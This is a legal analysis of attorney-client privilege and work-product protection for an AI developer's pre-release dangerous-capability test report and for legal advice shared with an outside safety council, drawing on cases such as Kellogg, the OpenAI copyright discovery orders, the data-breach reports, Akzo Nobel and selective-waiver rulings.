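The most generous test for companies comes from *In re Kellogg Brown & Root*, a 2014 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. Harry Barko, who had worked for the defense contractor Kellogg Brown & Root (KBR), accused it of defrauding the US government on contracts in Iraq. KBR had already investigated possible misconduct through its legal department, and Barko asked for the files. The trial judge ordered KBR to produce them. According to Hughes Hubbard's *Righting the Ship*, the judge considered the inquiry a "compliance investigation" that KBR ran because regulations and its own policy called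 for one.

The trial judge had protected only communications that the company would not have made "but for" the need for legal advice. Under that test, a company that had to investigate anyway could hardly ever claim privilege. The D.C. Circuit rejected that test and held that privilege applies if legal advice was "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation, whatever its other purposes, as quoted in WilmerHale's *DC Circuit Issues Major Ruling Affirming Broad Applicability of Attorney-Client Privilege*. WilmerHale, which had filed a brief on the business side, welcomed this as a "highly-protective" standard. Privilege applied even though nonlawyers had conducted many of the interviews, because they worked under the legal department. Mondaq's *DC Circuit Upholds Protection of Attorney-Client Privilege in Internal Investigations* points out that it also did not matter whether a statute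 or regulation required the investigation.

The ruling concerned KBR's investigation of possible wrongdoing by its own people, a subject companies normally take to lawyers. A later opinion in the same case, *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* (Wilkins, 2015), traces the ruling to *Upjohn*, where company lawyers had also led an internal investigation. Finding out what a new product can do is a more ordinary part of making it, so the ruling may not cover all testing that the legal department supervises, though a developer's lawyer would like to read it that way.

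The Ninth Circuit took a narrower view of privilege in *In re Grand Jury* (2021). A grand jury in a criminal investigation had demanded documents from a company and its law firm, and both withheld some that mixed legal and tax advice. The trial court held them in contempt, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the orders because the documents' primary purpose was tax advice.

The company and the law firm had asked for a looser test borrowed from work-product protection. According to the court staff's summary of the amended opinion in the Ninth Circuit's *In re Grand Jury* (2022), that test protects a document if the company created it "because of" expected litigation and would not have created it in much the same form otherwise. The judges refused to extend the test to attorney-client privilege. One reason, given in a passage quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), was that parties might withhold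 key documents by claiming that worries about litigation had prompted them. The judges also feared that companies would add lawyers to every business decision in the hope of hiding it from later scrutiny. Critics make a similar complaint about counsel-directed testing.

The choice of legal test matters only in close cases. Suppose an outside law firm had commissioned the biological tests, and a judge found that they served the release decision somewhat more than the legal advice. The developer could still win under *Kellogg* but would lose in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states. If the two purposes were equally important, the result there would be uncertain, because the court left open whether legal advice must be "the" primary purpose or only "a" primary purpose.

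Cahill's *Ninth Circuit Applies "Primary Purpose" Test to Dual-Purpose Communications* (2022) lists the Second, Fifth, Sixth and D.C. Circuits as also using a primary-purpose test. The D.C. Circuit belongs on that list because it presented *Kellogg* as a clarification of the test, although in practice it made the test easier to meet. The U.S. Supreme Court took a case to settle the matter and heard the arguments described in Jenner & Block's *Supreme Court Hears Argument in Matter That May Expand Scope of Privilege*. Justice Brett Kavanaugh had written *Kellogg* as an appeals judge. Two weeks after the argument, in January 2023, the Court dismissed the case without deciding it.

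State law usually applies in personal injury suits. In *Costco v. Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court told judges to look at the dominant purpose of the relationship between lawyer and client, not of each document. If the client hired the lawyer for legal advice, the lawyer's whole letter is privileged, including the facts in it, though the other side can still get those facts from other sources. This rule would help a California developer whose outside lawyers wrote up the test results, but it would do little for a report that a safety team wrote for its managers.

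### The October 2025 order against OpenAI

In October 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected most of OpenAI's privilege claims over documents that included internal discussions of its models, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). She examined the documents after authors and news publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement challenged its refusal to hand them over.

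One of the documents was a spreadsheet in which OpenAI employees described and evaluated prompts to a ChatGPT model and the model's responses, according to an article on Mondaq. It looks a lot like the results in the developer's report. OpenAI argued that its in-house lawyers had told staff to work together on copyright compliance, that employees and lawyers had written the prompts as a result, and that the spreadsheet included requests for legal advice.

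Wang accepted that lawyers may have directed the work, but she found the spreadsheet unprivileged. Rosenthal, Favro and colleagues (2025) quote her reasons in *eDiscovery Case Law Update*. The spreadsheet had no "Privileged and Confidential" label, no comments from in-house counsel and no actual legal advice. Favro adds that two entries suggested contacting in-house counsel, but this was not enough to make it privileged.

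A label alone would probably not have protected the spreadsheet, because it would still have contained employees' evaluations of a product. The subject should have helped OpenAI more, because whether a response infringes copyright is partly a legal question, and lawyers can reasonably say they need examples to answer it. Whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen is a question for biologists, so a developer would find it harder to present a test of that ability as a request for legal advice.

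OpenAI had also withheld emails and messages on Slack, the workplace chat service. Favro describes how Wang divided them:

| Material | What OpenAI had to produce | What it could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Emails about training ChatGPT models | A general question from one nonlawyer to another | A passage repeating earlier legal advice |
| Slack messages about technical problems and the risks of certain models | Most of the redacted passages, in which employees neither repeated legal advice nor applied legal principles | Two passages recording earlier advice from OpenAI's lawyers |
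| Slack messages about model safety and training | Messages in which employees considered ignoring legal advice or asked whether the lawyers had answered a question | Messages reflecting the lawyers' legal concerns |
| A Slack channel set up at the general counsel's direction | Several messages that neither asked for legal advice nor gave it | Messages that did |

How embarrassing a message is has little to do with whether it is privileged. OpenAI had to produce the messages about ignoring legal advice because they didn't reveal what the lawyers had said, even though a jury might find them more damaging than the advice itself. An AI developer that released a model against a warning could likewise have to produce chat messages in which its managers discussed the warning.

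OpenAI lost its attempt to withhold an entire conversation about deleting data from Library Genesis, an online collection of pirated books. In the order reproduced in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI loses yet another discovery motion* (2025), Wang found the vast majority of the messages "plainly devoid of any request for legal advice". A lawyer's only contribution was to rename the channel from "excise-libgen" to "project-clear". Wang also ruled that a document's title is not privileged unless the title itself reveals privileged information.

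Her order is one magistrate judge's ruling in a copyright case, and OpenAI lost partly because it offered so little evidence. Rosenthal and colleagues report that she dismissed some of its claims as "ipse dixit", meaning that they rested only on OpenAI's word. Better evidence might have changed the result for some of the documents. Favro stresses that the judge never suggested privilege could not cover technical subjects, and she did protect lawyers' advice about model safety.

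The magistrate judge who accepted Workday's privilege claim over its bias-testing data had stronger evidence of lawyers' involvement, since counsel had selected the data. The two rulings are compatible if privilege depends on how much the lawyers shaped the contents. An in-house lawyer who tells engineers to test a model and has no further involvement has done little more than OpenAI's lawyers did.

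### Prompts that lawyers write for a lawsuit

Two other AI copyright cases protected prompts and responses much more strongly, but as work product. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), authors claimed that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on their books. Their lawyers had asked ChatGPT to summarize the books and attached accurate summaries to the complaint. OpenAI wanted every prompt and response from this testing, including any that hurt the authors' case.

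Akin's *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit* (2026) reports that the court made the plaintiffs disclose the prompts and responses behind the results in their complaint, but let them withhold their unsuccessful tests. The plaintiffs' lawyers had written the prompts, and the wording reflected their thinking about how to question ChatGPT. The court therefore treated the unsuccessful tests as opinion work product, meaning material that reveals a lawyer's thoughts. To get them, OpenAI had to show that the lawyers' thinking was at issue in the case and that it had a compelling need for the material, and it showed neither.

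In May 2025, a federal court in California followed *Tremblay* in a lawsuit that Concord and other music publishers had brought against Anthropic. The publishers had produced the prompts they relied on, and Anthropic asked for the rest. According to Mondaq, the court refused, saying that Anthropic was asking for a "sweeping" waiver.

These rulings may not protect a developer's own prompts, because in both cases lawyers were gathering evidence for a lawsuit they were about to bring. The safety team in the example chose its prompts to find out whether the model was dangerous, before anybody had made a claim. Biologists wrote the prompts, so the wording shows how biologists would approach the task, not a legal strategy. Even if a lawyer had signed the contract with the biologists, a judge might well see their results as facts.

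If the developer's lawyers instead wrote 200 prompts after an injury, to see whether the model could have given the attacker a particular instruction, *Tremblay* would help keep those prompts from the plaintiff. It wouldn't protect the 14 pages of results from before the release. If the developer used some of the new tests in its defense, it would also have to disclose whatever it relied on.

### Reports on data breaches

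Most of the useful case law involves companies that have been hacked. After a breach, the company hires forensic experts to find out how the attackers got in. It needs their report both to repair its systems and to prepare for lawsuits, so judges have had to decide whether the company would have wanted much the same report even if no lawyers had been involved.

The retailer Target kept these uses apart after hackers stole its customers' payment card data in 2013. Two teams from Verizon investigated. One did an ordinary investigation for several card companies, and Target did not claim privilege over that team's work. The other worked for Target's lawyers to help them advise the company about the breach. When banks suing Target asked for material from the lawyers' investigation in 2015, a federal magistrate judge mostly refused. He noted that the banks could learn how the breach happened from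 other evidence Target had produced.

Target had to hand over emails in which its chief executive updated the board on the data breach. Directors are within the privileged relationship, but the emails weren't privileged because they neither asked for legal advice nor gave it. An AI developer's chief executive could likewise create an unprivileged document by summarizing a dangerous test result for the board.

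Capital One had less success claiming privilege. The bank already had a contract with the cybersecurity firm Mandiant when it discovered a breach in 2019. It hired outside lawyers, who signed a new agreement for Mandiant to do essentially the same work under their direction. Mandiant sent its report to the lawyers first, but the report eventually went to the board, about 50 employees, four regulators and the bank's accountant.

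In 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to produce Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach, and a district judge upheld the order. They ruled only on work-product protection, using the "because of" test. They accepted that Capital One expected lawsuits over a breach affecting about 100 million people. But the bank could not show that Mandiant would have written a substantially different report if no lawsuits had been expected. Capital One had paid Mandiant's original retainer as a "business critical" expense, not a legal one, and the later agreement with the bank's lawyers hardly changed Mandiant's work.

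The law firm Clark Hill tried to use Target's approach after a hacker obtained information about one of its clients, the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui. Guo sued the firm and asked for a report by Duff & Phelps, consultants whom the firm's outside lawyers had hired. Clark Hill said it had run two investigations, and that another cybersecurity company had handled the ordinary one. In 2021, Judge James Boasberg found little support for this in the record, which showed no sign that the other company had produced any comparable findings. The Duff & Phelps report seemed to be the only full account of what had happened.

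Clark Hill had shared that report with its leadership, its IT staff and the FBI, and the report contained pages of advice on improving security. Boasberg rejected both of the firm's claims. He found that Clark Hill had really wanted Duff & Phelps's cybersecurity expertise, not advice from its own lawyers. *Kellogg* binds his court in Washington, so even the most generous purpose test did not protect a report that a company had mainly used to understand and fix a technical problem.

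The fourth case is closer to AI safety because it involved a company searching its own platform for dangers to the public. After news broke in 2018 that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users, Facebook hired a law firm to lead a review of other apps that might have misused data. Facebook publicly described the review as a way of protecting users, and suspended tens of thousands of apps. The Massachusetts attorney general demanded information about the apps and developers the review had identified. Facebook refused, citing attorney-client privilege and work-product protection.

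The state's highest court ruled in 2021 that most of the requests sought facts, which Facebook could not make privileged by having lawyers collect them. The court agreed that the review was work product, because Facebook had started it in expectation of litigation and it differed from the company's routine enforcement against apps. But the attorney general had shown a substantial need for the factual material and could not get it elsewhere without undue hardship. The court sent the case back to the trial court to separate the facts from the lawyers' opinions, which stayed protected.

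If lawyers lead an AI developer's tests because they expect lawsuits, the results may be protected at first, but an investigator may still obtain them.

### The developer's 30 pages

Under these rulings, the first 27 pages of the developer's report are almost certainly not privileged. The safety team wrote them so that management could make a business decision, and no lawyer chose the tests or asked for the results. Work-product protection would not apply either, because nobody was threatening to sue. The general counsel's three pages are privileged, but attaching them does not make the rest of the report privileged. The developer could redact those three pages and produce the rest.

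The developer would also struggle to argue that it had tested the model mainly because of legal risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published safety frameworks that commit them to testing for dangerous abilities. A plaintiff could cite such a commitment, as Capital One's opponents cited the Mandiant contract, to show that the company would have done the work anyway. Under *Kellogg*, an investigation that a rule or policy requires can still be privileged, but only if getting legal advice was also a significant purpose.

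Small parts of the 27 pages might still be protected. If the team wrote that "counsel thinks this result triggers a duty to report", the developer could redact that sentence, as OpenAI could redact passages repeating its lawyers' advice. If the general counsel asked the lead tester to explain the results in a separate email, that email could be privileged under *Upjohn* even if its content was much the same as the nine pages of interpretation. Repeating the nine pages to a lawyer later would not make the pages themselves privileged.

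Sending an existing document to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged either. If the safety team finished its report on Monday and copied in the general counsel on Tuesday, it would still have written the report for the same purpose. Wang's treatment of the Slack channels suggests that a judge would consider what each person contributed rather than rely on the list of recipients.

Suppose that outside lawyers had commissioned the tests before they began, chosen the questions and used the answers in a memo on liability. The assessment would then have a real chance of being privileged, particularly in Washington, or in California if state law applied. The most important factor would be how management used it. If the lawyers' report was the only one, and managers relied on it to decide whether to release the model and which safeguards to add, the facts would resemble those in Clark Hill's case.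 A judge could conclude that the developer had wanted the biologists' expertise and had routed it through a law firm.

The privilege claim would be safer if the safety team had done its own tests and written its own report, as in Target's case. The lawyers could then say truthfully that their report served a different purpose, and a plaintiff would have less need for it. But the developer would also have an unprivileged report that it could give to the council, which is a problem for a general counsel who wants to keep the council uninformed. Without the safety team's report, the developer has a stronger practical reason to withhold the lawyers' report but a weaker legal claim to do so. Workday's success shows that a company can sometimes protect test data anyway, but a developer can't safely count on that when it needs the same data to decide on a release.

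Apart from any waiver, sending the lawyers' report to the council could also affect whether it was privileged in the first place. The judges in the Capital One and Clark Hill cases treated who had received the reports as evidence of their purpose. If the council received the lawyers' report to advise on safety, a plaintiff would argue that safety was its purpose all along. The general counsel is right to raise this about a report that lawyers commissioned. In the example, however, the way the safety team wrote the report and management used it already makes its purpose clear.

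### Europe and England

If a developer operates in Europe, even the general counsel's three pages may not be privileged. In 2003, European Commission officials investigating a suspected cartel searched the offices of Akzo Nobel and its subsidiary Akcros Chemicals in England and copied two emails between a manager and one of Akzo Nobel's in-house lawyers. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that the emails were not protected, because legal privilege in the Commission's competition investigations covers only communications with independent lawyers. The judges considered that an employee cannot be as independent of the company as an outside lawyer, even if both belong to the same bar and follow the same ethical rules.

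The protection also covers only lawyers entitled to practice in the European Economic Area. On a strict reading, it would not protect a liability memo from a San Francisco law firm, even though the firm is independent of the developer.

The EU's AI Act lets the Commission demand documents from providers of general-purpose AI models. It is unsettled whether the *Akzo Nobel* rule applies to those demands. The Commission could argue that it should, since the same institution is investigating and an in-house lawyer is no more independent when the subject is AI. A developer could answer that the 2010 judgment covered only competition investigations. Until a court decides, a company that wants to protect its legal advice in Europe has good reason to get it from an outside lawyer qualified there. Using an outside lawyer would still not protect test results that the lawyer had merely received.

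English law protects advice from in-house lawyers, but it defines the client more narrowly than *Upjohn* does. In *Three Rivers* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that the client consists only of the people the company has authorized to seek and receive legal advice on its behalf. If the lead tester isn't one of them, what the tester tells the general counsel about the model may not be privileged. A separate protection covers communications made mainly for litigation that is under way or reasonably in prospect, but it would not cover communications about a routine test before release.

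In England, a company can withhold privileged advice even from its shareholders. English courts had assumed for more than a century that a company generally could not claim privilege against them, and investors suing the mining company Glencore relied on that rule in *Aabar v. Glencore*. The High Court rejected the rule in 2024, so owning shares in a developer would not entitle someone to read the general counsel's three pages.

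## Whether showing it to an outsider waives the protection

The general counsel's three pages are privileged, and the developer risks losing that protection by sending them to the council. If a judge later found that the developer had waived the privilege, a plaintiff could read what the company's lawyer thought about its liability.

The work-product rules need a different example, because the safety team wrote its report before anyone expected a lawsuit. Suppose that six months after the release, an attacker who used the model injures several people. The developer's outside lawyers expect a lawsuit, order new tests and write a 12-page defense memo about the results. The memo is work product, and the parts that advise the client are also privileged. The council asks for both the report and the memo.

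As a general rule, voluntarily disclosing privileged material to any third party waives the privilege, according to Murphy's opinion for the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, in *In re Qwest Communications International Inc* (2006). Consultants usually count as third parties, according to McGuireWoods' *How Does the Privilege Apply to Independent Contractors* (2004).

The council members' confidentiality agreements don't change this by themselves, because promising to keep quiet doesn't make the members part of the relationship between the company and its lawyer. But courts make exceptions for some outsiders, mostly people the lawyer or client needs to get legal work done.

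### Experts who help the lawyer

Louis Kovel, a former IRS agent, was an accountant at a law firm. He refused to tell a grand jury what one of the firm's clients, who was under investigation for tax offenses, had told him, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, threw out the contempt judgment. The judges compared an accountant to an interpreter, because accounting is a foreign language to some lawyers. They reasoned that a client who needs an accountant to explain the figures is still seeking the lawyer's advice.

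No privilege exists under the exception "if the advice sought is the accountant's rather than the lawyer's", a condition that Golding & Golding's *Kovel Letter Attorney Client Privilege Risk in IRS Voluntary Disclosure* quotes from the opinion. The same court read the exception narrowly in *United States v. Ackert* (1999). A company's tax lawyer had questioned an investment banker about a deal the banker had proposed, so that the lawyer could advise on its tax consequences. The court refused to protect the conversations because the banker was giving the lawyer new information, not explaining what the client had said.

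The general counsel could therefore ask an outside biologist to explain the 14 pages of results without waiving the protection. A contracted evaluator is a harder case. If it runs its own tests and decides whether the model is dangerous, it supplies new information, as the banker did, and the company wants that opinion for its own sake. The council members are even less like Kovel, because the developer set up the council to hear their views on safety, not to help its lawyer understand biology.

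### Outsiders who work like employees

Bieter, a partnership, wanted to develop farmland in Minnesota. When the project failed, the partnership sued competing developers, alleging that they had bribed local officials. Its opponents asked for legal communications that Bieter had shared with Dennis Klohs, a consultant whose contract stated that he was not an agent, employee or partner. The trial court ordered Bieter to produce them.

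The Eighth Circuit, which covers Minnesota and six other states, disagreed. In *In re Bieter Company* (Heaney, 1994), the court explained that Klohs worked from Bieter's office, saw one of its two principals every day, represented it to tenants and city officials, and sometimes met the lawyers alone. He was "the functional equivalent of an employee", and *Upjohn*'s reasons for protecting employees applied to him too, because the lawyers needed what he knew.

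The court also required a person with that status to meet the conditions it used for actual employees. The person must communicate with the lawyer to get legal advice for the company, at a superior's direction, about something within the person's duties. The company must also limit the communication to people who need to know it. The Ninth Circuit later adopted the *Bieter* approach in *United States v. Graf*, according to McGuireWoods' *Ninth Circuit Adopts Both the Bieter and the Bevill Doctrines*, so the approach is available in California's federal courts.

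A council member who reads a few reports a year has little in common with Klohs. To use this exception, the developer would have to tell a judge that its overseers were practically its staff, after telling the public that they were independent. It would also have to show that the members read the general counsel's pages to help the company get legal advice. The developer would have a better chance with an evaluator who spends a year in its offices, testing models on the safety team's instructions. But working that closely with the company would also make outsiders doubt the evaluator's judgment.

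### Allies with a shared legal interest

The common-interest rule lets two companies facing the same lawsuit exchange privileged material without waiver, so that their lawyers can cooperate. Heaney quotes an influential draft of the federal privilege rules, which covers communications from a client or its lawyer "to a lawyer representing another in a matter of common interest". Under that wording, the developer would have to send its pages to a lawyer for the council, but the council in the example doesn't have one.

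New York's common-interest exception also requires the parties to share a legal interest in litigation that is pending or that they reasonably expect. The state's highest court ruled this way in *Ambac v. Countrywide* (2016), where the bond insurer Ambac wanted messages that Bank of America and the mortgage lender Countrywide had exchanged before their merger closed. The two companies argued that they had needed to share legal advice to complete the merger. The majority thought companies planning a merger already had enough reason to share information, and feared that a wider exception would invite abuse.

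Judge Jenny Rivera dissented, pointing out that privilege itself does not depend on a lawsuit and that clients often want advice to avoid one. Her argument suits a developer deciding whether to release a model. Many federal courts apply the exception without requiring litigation. California uses another test, under which the company must show that sharing the advice was reasonably necessary to accomplish the purpose for which it consulted the lawyer.

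The council would have trouble meeting any of these versions of the exception, because its interest is in safety. The developer and the council may both want to prevent an attack, but that does not give them a common legal position. If the injured people also threatened to sue the council members for endorsing the release, the members could hire a lawyer to exchange material with the developer's lawyer. The exception would then help the members defend themselves, but it would come too late to help them judge the release.

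### Selective waiver

A company that fits none of these exceptions can still argue for selective waiver. The idea comes from a case against Diversified Industries, which was accused in the 1970s of using a secret fund to bribe other companies' buyers. A law firm investigated and reported to Diversified's board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) subpoenaed the report, and Diversified handed it over. Weatherhead, which was suing Diversified, then wanted the report too.

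In *Diversified Industries, Inc. v. Meredith* (1977), Judges Henley and Heaney disagreed over whether the law firm's report was privileged. Henley thought the firm had done a factual investigation that nonlawyers could have done just as well. But in 1978 the full Eighth Circuit held that the report was privileged and that giving it to the SEC was only a "limited waiver". The court reasoned that a stricter rule might discourage companies from hiring independent lawyers to investigate them. The ruling helped Diversified little, because Weatherhead had already obtained the information, which Henley attributed to disclosures by the SEC.

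Few courts followed. *Court Rejects Selective Waiver Doctrine for Privileged Materials* (Steskal, 2012) lists nine federal appeals courts that had rejected selective waiver before the Ninth Circuit did. The list includes the Seventh Circuit, though Murphy read that court's 1997 ruling on a related question as leaving the issue open.

In Murphy's own case, the telephone company Qwest gave the SEC and the Department of Justice over 220,000 pages of protected documents while they were investigating it, and kept back another 390,000. Investors were already suing Qwest over many of the same events, and they asked for whatever the agencies had received. Qwest argued that companies would stop cooperating with investigators if it meant losing their privilege. The Tenth Circuit was unconvinced, partly because Qwest had cooperated even though nearly every appeals court to consider the question had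 refused to preserve privilege in that situation.

Qwest also relied on its confidentiality agreements with the agencies. These let the agencies share the documents when the law required it or when sharing would help them carry out their duties, and the Justice Department could also pass them to other state, local and federal agencies. Murphy thought such loose terms gave Qwest's argument little support. He also said the ruling did not cover disclosure to someone who is not an adversary, or an agreement that bars further disclosure without the company's consent. An AI developer could cite both reservations if it had shown privileged pages to its council under strict terms, but it would still have to overcome the general rule about third parties.

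The documents in *In re Pacific Pictures* came from a long fight over Superman. Justia's *Pacific Pictures Corp., et al. v. USDC-CALA* (2012) describes how a lawyer left a company run by Marc Toberoff, who had a joint venture with the heirs of Superman's creators, and took copies of their files. DC Comics based a lawsuit on the files. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate the lawyer, and they subpoenaed the documents, promising not to give them to anyone outside government unless a law or court order required it. Toberoff complied, and DC Comics argued that doing so had waived privilege.

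In *In re Pacific Pictures* (O'Scannlain, 2012), the Ninth Circuit held that a party that voluntarily gives privileged documents to the government permanently waives the privilege. Privilege exists to encourage clients to speak frankly to their lawyers, and letting them later show the advice to prosecutors without waiving privilege does not serve that purpose. The prosecutors' promise of confidentiality did not preserve the privilege, because it came long after the legal advice. According to Morgan Lewis' *Ninth Circuit Rejects “Selective Waiver” of Attorney-Client Privilege*, being victims of the crime under investigation did not give the heirs in the case a common interest with the government.

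The developer could point out that its council members signed their agreements before the general counsel wrote the three pages. That answers the court's point about timing but not its main objection, because the general counsel would have had to write the same advice for management whether or not a council existed.

The best argument for selective waiver comes from Judge Danny Boggs, who dissented when the Sixth Circuit rejected it in 2002. As Murphy quotes him, the choice is usually between the government alone seeing a document and nobody outside the company seeing it. Plaintiffs lose nothing if the company would otherwise have kept the document to itself. The First Circuit, which Murphy also quotes, objected that such exceptions have "no logical terminus". If privilege survives disclosure to the SEC, a company will ask for the same treatment when it shows its legal advice to an auditor,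 a bank or a business partner.

Boggs's argument applies better to a voluntary council than to prosecutors. Qwest cooperated because the agencies could punish it. A council that can only give advice has no such leverage, so Qwest's behavior is weak evidence about whether an AI developer would share legal advice at the risk of losing privilege. Even so, judges have been reluctant to create the exception themselves, and Congress has allowed selective disclosure only in particular settings, such as banks sharing material with their supervisors.

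A company may keep its privilege when it has no choice about disclosing. Steskal notes that the Ninth Circuit left this possibility open, and that a California appeals court had gone further in 2008, holding that companies that gave documents to the government under threat of indictment had not really done so voluntarily. But the company has to resist disclosure, and the Ninth Circuit counted it against Toberoff's side that they had not even redacted the privileged passages. A developer that volunteers its lawyer's advice to a council would have little basis for claiming coercion.

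### Why work product is harder to lose

Disputes over outside auditors have given courts their best chance to compare attorney-client privilege with work-product protection. Showing legal advice to a company's accountants waives the privilege, according to Faegre Drinker's *The DC Circuit Gets It Right in Deloitte*. Companies in these disputes therefore fall back on work-product protection, which they lose only by showing the material to an adversary or a conduit to one. Two cases show that waiver depends heavily on what the auditor could do to the company.

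The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did research for the Pentagon, and the Defense Contract Audit Agency checked its expenses. MIT gave the agency its lawyers' bills and minutes of meetings. The IRS, which was examining MIT's tax-exempt status, then demanded the same documents. In *United States v. MIT* (1997), the First Circuit held that MIT had waived both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection by showing the documents to the audit agency. Even though the two were on good terms, the agency was a potential adversary because it had to check whether MIT was overcharging the government and could sue to recover the money.

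Dow Chemical did better in a tax dispute with the government, which sought three documents from Dow's independent auditor, Deloitte (Sentelle, 2010). The D.C. Circuit ruled that Dow had not waived work-product protection by showing documents to Deloitte, but it sent one document back to the trial judge to decide whether it was work product at all, according to FindLaw's *US v. Deloitte LLP* (2010).

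The government had argued that an auditor might end up in a dispute with its client. The court asked the narrower question of whether Deloitte could be Dow's adversary in the kind of litigation the documents concerned. Dow's dispute was with the tax authorities, and Deloitte would not be suing Dow for unpaid taxes. The court also considered whether Deloitte was likely to pass the documents to an adversary. It found that Dow could reasonably expect confidentiality, because auditors have a professional duty not to reveal what clients show them.

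If a court followed *Deloitte*, the developer could probably show the defense memo to its council without losing work-product protection. The memo concerns claims by the people injured in the attack, and the council members won't bring those claims. But the developer must also have good reason to expect the council to keep the memo confidential. Council members aren't bound by an auditor's professional code, so their contracts would have to require confidentiality. If the council's charter let members publish their concerns or warn the authorities, a plaintiff would argue that the developer had no good reason to expect the memo to stay private. Many people would want a safety council to have those powers. The developer could let the council keep them and still protect the memo by allowing members to publish their own conclusions but not the lawyers' documents.

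Showing the memo to an agency investigating the attack would be much riskier. Even then, according to Murphy, the Fourth Circuit has held that a company that loses protection for the facts its lawyers collected still keeps it for their opinions. That distinction would protect the defense strategy but not the test results, which would be more useful to both the council and the plaintiff.

### How far a waiver spreads

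The developer's lawyers worry less about losing protection for the three pages than about losing it for everything else they have written on the subject. Congress limited this danger in 2008 by enacting Federal Rule of Evidence 502. Under Rule 502(a), a waiver extends to undisclosed material only if the company waived intentionally, the disclosed and undisclosed material concern the same subject, and the two "ought in fairness to be considered together". The fairness condition mainly targets a company that shows a court the helpful half of its legal advice and withholds the rest.

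This part of the rule covers only disclosures in a federal proceeding or to a federal office or agency. It would apply if the developer sent the three pages to a US government institute, but not if it sent them to a private council. For the council, judges would rely on earlier court decisions, some of which would help the developer. After the lawyer Alan Dershowitz published a book about his client Claus von Bülow, opponents in a civil suit sought the rest of the two men's conversations. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), the Second Circuit held that von Bülow had waived privilege only for what the book revealed, because he had not used that material against anyone in court. The First Circuit took the same approach in 2003 to a company whose lawyer had shared his views with a business partner. Some courts find broader waivers, and state rules vary.

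Under Rule 502(b), a company that inadvertently discloses privileged material keeps the privilege if it took reasonable care beforehand and acted promptly afterward. This could help if someone attached the wrong file to an email in a federal lawsuit, but it could not help a developer that deliberately sent the pages to its council.

Under Rule 502(d), a federal judge can order that a disclosure connected with the case before the court does not waive the protection. The order binds every other federal and state court, so it gives much stronger protection than an agreement without an order, which binds only the parties. Companies use these orders to hand over huge numbers of documents without checking each one as carefully.

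The developer can't use such an order to brief its council before the release, because nobody has sued and there is no judge to ask for one. After the attack there might be a federal lawsuit, but the council would want the memo to advise on safety, and the developer would struggle to explain how that was connected with the litigation. An order also can't make an ordinary document privileged. An order might help if the judge or the parties brought in an outside expert to examine the model as part of the case. The developer could then show the expert protected material without worrying that doing so would waive the protection against plaintiffs in other courts.

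### OpenAI's deleted datasets

In the copyright case against OpenAI, a single phrase led to a dispute over waiver. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on two datasets made from pirated books, Books1 and Books2, and deleted the datasets in mid-2022. In March 2024, its outside lawyers told the authors suing it that it had deleted them "due to their non-use". But in January 2025, an OpenAI lawyer testified that legal counsel had been involved in the decision, and the company refused to discuss its reasons further.

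OpenAI then weakened its own position. In June 2025, it tried to replace the earlier letters with versions that left out the explanation. In July, it told the authors that it did not believe any of its reasons were nonprivileged.

On November 24, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ruled that OpenAI had waived privilege. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney client privilege* (2025) called the ruling one of the company's biggest discovery losses. The waiver covered all 2022 communications about the reasons for the deletion, as well as internal references to Library Genesis, the source of the books. According to Sterne Kessler's *Privilege Preserved*, OpenAI's in-house lawyers would also have had to testify.

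OpenAI (2025) objected that "non-use" described when it had deleted the datasets, not why. It added that even if the phrase had revealed a reason, the disclosure was inadvertent and had not disadvantaged the authors, so Rule 502 ruled out waiver. At a hearing in January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein said the company's wavering was "not a good look", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Bid to Shield Lawyer Messages Vexes Copyright Judge* (2026). But he overturned Wang's ruling on February 6.

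Wang had reasoned that if all of OpenAI's reasons were privileged, the one it disclosed must have been privileged too. Stein answered that the phrase revealed no legal advice. He quoted the Sixth Circuit's statement in *In re FirstEnergy* (2025) that disclosing nonprivileged material "never waives the attorney-client privilege".

Wang had also penalized OpenAI for making its claims a "moving target". Stein agreed that the company had worded one claim badly and had wrongly told a witness not to answer a question about nonprivileged facts. But it had always claimed privilege for its communications with lawyers, and he did not think its mistakes justified taking the privilege away.

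The remaining dispute was whether OpenAI had waived privilege by denying that it infringed copyright willfully. A company can waive privilege without disclosing anything if it relies on its lawyers' advice in court or argues that it honestly believed its conduct was legal. Wang thought OpenAI's denial amounted to such an argument. Stein disagreed, because the authors have to prove willfulness and OpenAI can deny it without bringing in what its lawyers said. OpenAI had promised not to argue that it believed its conduct was legal, and it would risk losing the privilege if its employees testified to such a belief.

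This last point could matter more to an AI developer than anything it sends its council. After an attack, the developer might want to tell a jury that it released the model in good faith, after its lawyers cleared the release and its council endorsed it. That defense could make the general counsel's three pages discoverable even if no council member had seen them.

Stein's decision is one trial judge's ruling, and it concerned a phrase in a letter to opponents rather than a report to overseers. It came ten months after the authors' motion. A cautious lawyer could reasonably conclude that the law favors the developer and still not want to test it in court.

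### Five possible recipients

The table below applies these rules to the two documents, assuming the developer discloses them voluntarily and in confidence. "Undecided" means no court has ruled on that kind of recipient, so the outcome given is a prediction based on the most similar cases.

| Recipient | General counsel's three pages (privilege) | Lawyers' defense memo (work product) |
|---|---|---|
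| Non-employee director | Survives, if the director reads them as a board member and does not pass them on | Survives |
| Trustee who chooses some directors | Probably waived, unless a court treats the trustee as part of the client. Undecided | Probably survives. Undecided |
| Unpaid council member | Probably waived. Undecided | Probably survives under strict confidentiality terms. Undecided |
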